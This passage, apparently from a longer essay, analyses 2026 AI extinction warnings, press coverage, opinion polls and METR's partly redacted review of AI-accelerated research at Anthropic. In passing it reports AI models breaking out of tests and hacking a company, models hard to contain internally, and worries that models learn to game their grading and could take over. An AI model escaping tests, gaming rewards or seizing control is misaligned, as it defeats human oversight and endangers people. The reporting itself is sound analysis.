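In 1,000 such situations, the losses would be coming in 200. The company head would warn in 180 of those 200 and in 480 of the other 800, so only 27% of the 660 warnings would be true. The economist would give 100 true warnings and 40 false ones, so 71% would be true.

Amodei may sincerely believe his warning, but his sincerity is little evidence that it is right. People who believe that AI will soon transform the economy are more likely than others to start AI companies, and many would sincerely give the same warning whether or not they were right.

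Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. A listener who sees the company head's warning in five headlines and mistakes them for five independent warnings would, by the same arithmetic, raise the 20% estimate to about 65%. The estimate should still be 27%, because all five headlines report the same person's warning.

Reassurance from the same company head would be more informative, since it is rarer. Assuming the company head always either warns or reassures people, the chance of reassurance is 10% if the losses are coming and 40% if they are not. Hearing reassurance should lower the listener's estimate of the chance that the losses are coming from 20% to about 6%. That is a reason to take McCrory's findings seriously, although Anthropic may also benefit from calming regulators. His comparison of exposed and less exposed workers also has an advantage over Amodei's warning, because it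 uses government employment data that economists outside Anthropic can check.

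## The extinction warnings of September 2026

Amodei made his forecast about jobs as a chief executive with a product to sell, and he gave no probability. In September 2026 a researcher who had just quit his company warned that AI could kill everyone. A colleague who stayed then estimated the probability of that happening within a set period. Within a month, several pollsters had asked Americans what they thought.

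### A resignation and a reply

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

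Coxon gave other dates in the following days. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that on the BBC he gave two years as the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. These dates need not conflict, because people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone. But someone who followed the story casually would have heard him give several deadlines in a week without attaching a probability to any of them.

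Coxon's criticism of the companies was narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressure the companies are under, because researchers who see the hazards carry on, believing that a competitor would otherwise move faster. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in his four months there, but feared it would have to cut corners later (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

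Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in accordance with human goals and values. He wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans as ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He judged the risk from existing models to be low and was worried instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more powerful successors.

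Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic told *WIRED* it had consistently acknowledged AI's dangers as well as its benefits. On 12 September Amodei responded to the accusation of recklessness with an essay that called for deliberately slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, Hassabis called the direction correct, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". President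 Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million *people*, but one person can account for many views.

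Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because opposition to data centres had already turned many Americans against the industry. He also suggests there was an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people encounter it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma.

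### What the coverage kept of Hubinger's estimate

Accounts repeated Hubinger's number more accurately than the number in Amodei's warning. The table compares six accounts from the days after Hubinger's reply. All six gave the figure of more than 10% and the ten-year period, but they differed in what else they included.

| Account | No plan for superintelligence | Anthropic "trying its best" | Low risk from current models |
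|---|---|---|---|
| City AM | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Maxwell | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Nolan | Kept | Left out | Left out |
| Lichtenberg | Kept | Left out | Left out |
| Hopkins | Kept | Left out | Left out |
| SiliconANGLE | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Five of the six accounts included the alarming admission that there was no plan, but only Maxwell and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* included the two milder statements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted only the sentences about extinction. The BBC also included the low-risk judgement, in a passage that Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes, and noted that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe people out.

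Journalists were only partly responsible for the omission. Maxwell reproduces in full the post containing the 10% figure, and it doesn't include the judgement about current models. Hubinger evidently made that point in a separate post, so anyone who shared the first post spread the estimate without the judgement.

The omission matters because the two statements together describe a different danger from the 10% alone. If every year carried the same risk, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, starting now. If the risk is instead 0.1% a year for the first three years, it must average about 1.5% a year over the other seven to reach 10%. Someone who hears only the total might worry about the chatbot on their phone instead of what the companies build next, which is what Hubinger wanted to discuss.

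Smaller changes also affected the meaning. Maxwell's opening sentence turned "more than 10%" into "10%" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger's post did not include. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, has no time limit, so readers could take the figure as the chance that AI will ever do so. McGreevy's (2026) headline for *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* kept the ten-year limit, but the web page's title was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". The word "admits" presents one man's guess as a fact. Hopkins described Hubinger as Coxon's boss, although the two worked on different teams.

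Readers could also easily conflate the two men's timeframes. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. Hubinger said Coxon was correct but gave no probability for 2030.

Few accounts told readers whether 10% was an unusual estimate. Nolan did, citing a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is a stronger claim than this comparison suggests because it covers only ten years.

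### The polls that followed

Public First surveyed Americans for *Politico* less than a week after Coxon's post (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). CBS News published a poll on 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*), and YouGov then ran one with *The Economist* (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Quinnipiac University released results on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC followed in October (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

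| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
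| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |

*Politico*'s poll surveyed 2,064 adults online and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The three answers in the table add up to 63%, which most reports rounded up to two-thirds. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and someone who calls a risk moderate is probably not terrified. The word "now" also implies a change, which a single poll cannot measure.

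The share of people who want to halt AI depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. When *Politico* offered two, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and development should pause, and 31% said that it should continue for the sake of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the people who told *Politico* they wanted a pause may therefore have preferred a slowdown.

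Fear of extinction also did not necessarily mean agreement with Coxon and Hubinger, who were warning about AI that escapes human control. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist using AI. The survival questions contained no date, so they did not measure whether anyone had understood Hubinger's ten-year timeframe.

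### Whether the warnings changed opinion

SmarterArticles, a blog, concluded that the September warnings had increased public belief that AI might destroy humanity, writing that "the belief rose on cue". Its baseline was an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. Eleven months later, 63% told *Politico* that there was at least a moderate risk, an apparent rise of ten points.

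However, the two questions set different thresholds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could reasonably call it both unlikely and a moderate risk. Suppose that in both years, 53 of every 100 people put the chance at 30% or more, 10 put it between 10% and 30%, and 37 put it lower. If people call a chance of at least 30% "somewhat likely" and a chance of at least 10% a "moderate risk", the first poll would find 53% and the second 63%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

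Quinnipiac's 73% is even less comparable. Quinnipiac asked about concern that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a person who sees a 1% chance of that might well be somewhat concerned. The apparent rise across the three results, from 53% to 63% to 73%, could come entirely from the wording. The pollsters also recruited people in different ways and may have handled "don't know" answers differently.

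In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March poll and found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the two results could differ by roughly 4 points by chance. A large rise in pessimism is therefore very unlikely, though a rise of a point or two is possible.

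That stability doesn't show that the warnings failed, because the question was about daily life. A person could take Hubinger's estimate seriously and still expect AI to be useful at work next week. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. This is close to the 65% and 71% that YouGov found in the spring, but the result is also inconclusive because it comes from a different pollster.

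In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% and 44%. The two surveys are three years apart, so most of the rise among liberals could have happened before Coxon resigned.

The split suggests that listeners' politics now affect how they respond to such warnings, or that politicians' responses influence listeners. The gap was smaller in *Politico*'s poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

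Even a sudden jump in mid-September would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models broke out of a test and hacked another company, and more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter calling for ways to slow development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon's post. Amodei's essay appeared the day before *Politico*'s survey began.

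SmarterArticles also argues that people's fear has not affected their behaviour. Its main evidence is that only about 300 people joined a London march about AI safety in February, and that AI was not among the 16 worries Gallup measured in March. Both predate the September warnings. In the later polls, pollsters raised the subject of AI themselves, so the results can't show whether it has become a higher priority for voters. Some politicians responded to the warnings within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the former British minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Later in the month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but he had announced it five days before Coxon's post.

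### Fearing AI and distrusting the people who warn about it

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful. This overlap may seem odd, because those leaders are among the best-known people warning of the danger.

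The two attitudes are compatible because people can trust a company's honesty without trusting its competence. A listener who believes Hubinger also believes that Anthropic has no plan for the most dangerous thing it might build. The more honest such a statement seems, the less reason listeners have to rely on the company. Even a believable warning will not make people think better of a company that goes on building the technology. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was angry at the company rather than grateful for the candour.

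*Politico*'s poll supports this explanation. About half of its respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If these respondents resemble Quinnipiac's, many people who distrust AI leaders must also think those leaders are sincere. The distrust also seems to predate September, since Gallup's summer survey found similarly little trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

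The objection that such warnings are marketing, which critics also raised against Amodei's jobs forecast, is weaker against Coxon. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, wrote that if Anthropic took the danger seriously, it should include the danger in the prospectus for its share sale.

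People can want action without settling the question of motive. Jones wrote that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way. The public seems to agree. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Independent standards appeal both to people who fear the technology and to people who think its makers are exaggerating, since neither group wants the companies to judge themselves.

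The results don't show how the warnings affected trust in the people who gave them. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, and many people may see a researcher who resigns in protest differently. Coxon and Hubinger may have gained credibility while their industry lost it.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings even when they are sincere. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. In September 2026 Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. If these critics are right, a forecast of extinction could make people care less about biased software, false information and lost jobs.

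Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the responses.

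Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

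If catastrophe stories distract people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how these ratings differed between people who read the catastrophe headlines and the control group. The last column gives the corrected p-value, which is usually considered significant at 0.05 or less.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment in 2024 | Difference | Corrected p-value |
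|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

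Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the critics' prediction, although only the first is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. The experiments differed in that participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in June rated them all. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

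Participants were also already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In June, every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms and rated those harms as more likely, but rated the impact of the two about equally. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present problems.

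The word "automatically" matters because the critics' argument is partly about institutions. A survey participant can rate bias, job losses and extinction all as serious, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. A month of hearings on superintelligence could delay a law on biased software even if every voter still cared about both. Hoes and Gilardi also asked everyone directly about present harms, which reminded the people who had just read about catastrophe that those harms exist.

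The researchers balanced their paid online panel for political ideology and gender, but it may differ from the public in other ways. Participants answered in 2024, before AI models had escaped from tests and hacked companies. Rewritten headlines are also a weaker stimulus than a safety researcher's warning that his own employer's technology might kill everyone. The September warnings may therefore have raised fear of extinction by more than a quarter of a point and drawn more attention away from other problems.

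## METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic and its withheld evidence

Hubinger's main worry in September was recursive self-improvement, but the best evidence of how far it had gone at Anthropic was inside the company. Two months later, METR, an outside group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the increase comes from AI itself. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so anyone who bases a timeline on the result has to take much of it on trust.

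### What METR saw and measured

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to them, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's figures therefore depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's records.

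METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then. The new rate is about 1.9 times the old one.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other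 companies' models.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR does not know how far the gains extend to work without clear answers.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

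The scores alone do not show why progress sped up. A company can also improve its models faster by buying more computing power, hiring more people or finding a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

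The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts earlier. The table shows how much this result depends on the 80% and the 1.9.

| Overall pace (old pace = 1) | Pace due to AI alone, if AI caused half the increase | Pace due to AI alone, if AI caused 80% |
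|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The people METR interviewed gave different accounts. One researcher used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

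Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a number of that size is plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the removed evidence. If computing power and better software each contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate without a larger contribution from computing power. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if it matters as much as their labour, they would have to work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

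The agreement between ten and twelve is suggestive, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If AI had raised the pace to only 1.3 times its earlier level, the same half-and-half assumption would require software to improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for harder ideas.

### What Anthropic removed

The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

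| METR's conclusion | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | A chart of scores, including those of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | The conclusion, without the specific evidence |
| AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | Part of the evidence, including interviews and staff polls |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | The conclusion, without the details |

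The withheld evidence may not be decisive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it.

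METR also found a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

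The difference matters because a doubling of progress due to AI is one of the warning thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, as headlines about forecasts often do. Anthropic could have included the uncertainty in a few words without revealing to competitors how to train a model.

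### From a pace to a date

METR did not forecast when AI would reach a milestone, but others treated its finding as a forecast. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than saying that test scores were rising faster, but they later explained the limit to well-specified tasks, the redactions and the disagreements within METR's team. They also wrote that METR had found no bottlenecks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) wrote more cautiously that METR had found no *obvious* bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

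Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) specified in its headline that the speed-up was in tests and that the company had restricted the evidence. Two weeks after METR's report, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), on the military news site Defense One, reported in its headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Like the first story about Amodei's jobs warning, it gave no probability.

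Forecasters supplied dates based on METR's report. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest reason for moving their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Because these forecasts rely on METR's finding, they don't independently confirm it.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, made the starkest forecast. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as *Forbes Australia* reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). According to Mowshowitz, he said on a podcast that month that he thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The two statements are compatible, because a takeover could be possible within a year but much more likely within three. But a listener who heard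 only the podcast's dates might expect a takeover by the end of 2027.

Mowshowitz counts Christiano's predictions among the prominent reactions to METR's report, but those predictions also depend on a separate argument. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. METR's finding affects estimates of how soon powerful systems might arrive, so a reader can accept it and still doubt that such systems would try to take control.

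### Old news, or a different cause

Mowshowitz thought many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz asked whether people had really needed three METR staff to believe what the companies were saying. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

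He is right that the number moved little, since the step from 1.5 to 1.9 is small beside an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside check than to the company's own claim, especially for the many Americans who have little or no trust in AI company leaders. METR had also shown that it would contradict Anthropic when it reviewed an earlier risk report in May (METR, 2026). It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence.

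Other critics accept that Anthropic sped up but dispute the reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for reaching good answers. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was only getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

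METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has sustained the faster pace since then, and the public version of the report omits much of the evidence that could settle it. Later scores should help settle it. If a one-off change of method explains the increase, Anthropic's models should keep gaining about 29 points a year, much as OpenAI's progress stayed roughly steady after its own jump. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the annual gain should keep growing, unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

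dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A sudden jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well. This suggests a milder acceleration, though still within METR's interval. An outsider could do this only because METR had been able to publish the scores.

### What other companies reported

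In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. *Decrypt*'s *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that its internal capability index had risen steadily and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *The News International*'s *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

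Both statements could be true, although they sound contradictory. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI to keep its progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, or the laboratory may have changed its view in the weeks between the two statements. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without comparable data from inside the company, nor can they tell whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than Google's for the reasons METR gives.

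Public releases do not make up for the withheld evidence. *Axios* reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies hold back their best systems for longer, forecasters who rely on public models will notice an acceleration late or mistake it for a pause. Mowshowitz notes that progress across Anthropic's public models alone could still be explained as a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models made this explanation much harder to defend.

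### Reviewers, published measures and legal duties

Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. If the removed material shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could be useful to malicious actors. Outsiders still need some way to check the conclusions without seeing the sensitive details.

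Anthropic's preferred solution is to let trusted reviewers see the withheld evidence and publish their reasoning. This can produce useful analysis, such as METR's comparison of the two August reports, which no outsider could have made from public documents. But the reviewers depend on the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

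Closer access can also leave a reviewer able to publish less of the evidence it sees. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. In the November project, METR saw much more, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. Sharing secrets with a reviewer also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its paid access to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

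A reviewer's judgement is also hard to assess when the field has no agreed method. Before METR's report, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Having several reviewers assess the same evidence separately would help, because readers could see whether they agreed. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

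Companies could instead publish more of their internal measures. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The index scores are more informative because outsiders can compare them with those of public models. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. If every large developer regularly published such scores and dates, forecasters could see an acceleration before the models came out. Rivals could learn from a score that something worked, which has some commercial value, but not how to copy it. Forecasters would still learn little about the causes of an acceleration, and the scores become less useful as models approach full marks on the tests.

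A company that publishes voluntarily can choose what to show and when to stop, but the law can require more. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. This was a stronger warning than its public August report gave. Companies that sell shares must disclose important risks and can face penalties for misleading investors. However, these rules protect buyers of shares, and "may imminently" does not specify how likely this is.

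Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then examine the removed material without publishing it, and call experts who disagree with METR to interpret it. But a subpoena would cover only one point in time, and the pace METR estimated may change within months. A standing reporting requirement would track it better, but lawmakers would first have to define what companies must measure. Lorica raises that difficulty when he asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A loose definition would require reports from nearly every laboratory that uses AI to write code, while a strict one could let a company double its pace without having to report it.

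## Arguments for and against publishing uncertain timelines

People who work on AI can publish uncertain estimates of when they expect AGI or keep them private. Even a law requiring companies to report how fast their models were improving would leave them that choice. People who worry about AI's dangers disagree about whether it is better to publish such estimates or withhold them, and many of their arguments depend on how audiences react.

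### The case for telling people

Amodei and Altman both defend early warnings on the grounds that everyone has a stake in the outcome. A forecast affects what people should study, how much they should save and whom they should vote for, so a specialist who withholds one leaves others to make these choices with less information. Benjamin Todd of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that most of the world has never heard the case for short timelines. He was commenting on *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

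The argument from people's right to know assumes that the information is good enough to use. A medical student who relied on Hinton's five-year forecast might have given up a good career in radiology. If the forecast had included a probability, the student could have weighed the risk against the rewards of the job. The right to know therefore supports publishing the uncertainty along with the date.

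Preparation also takes years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with the middle 80% of his probability spread from 3 to 100 years away. He doubts that the uncertainty will shrink much before AI is already changing the world, by which point governments will have only blunt responses left. He also warns officials against choosing whichever date suits them, and compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

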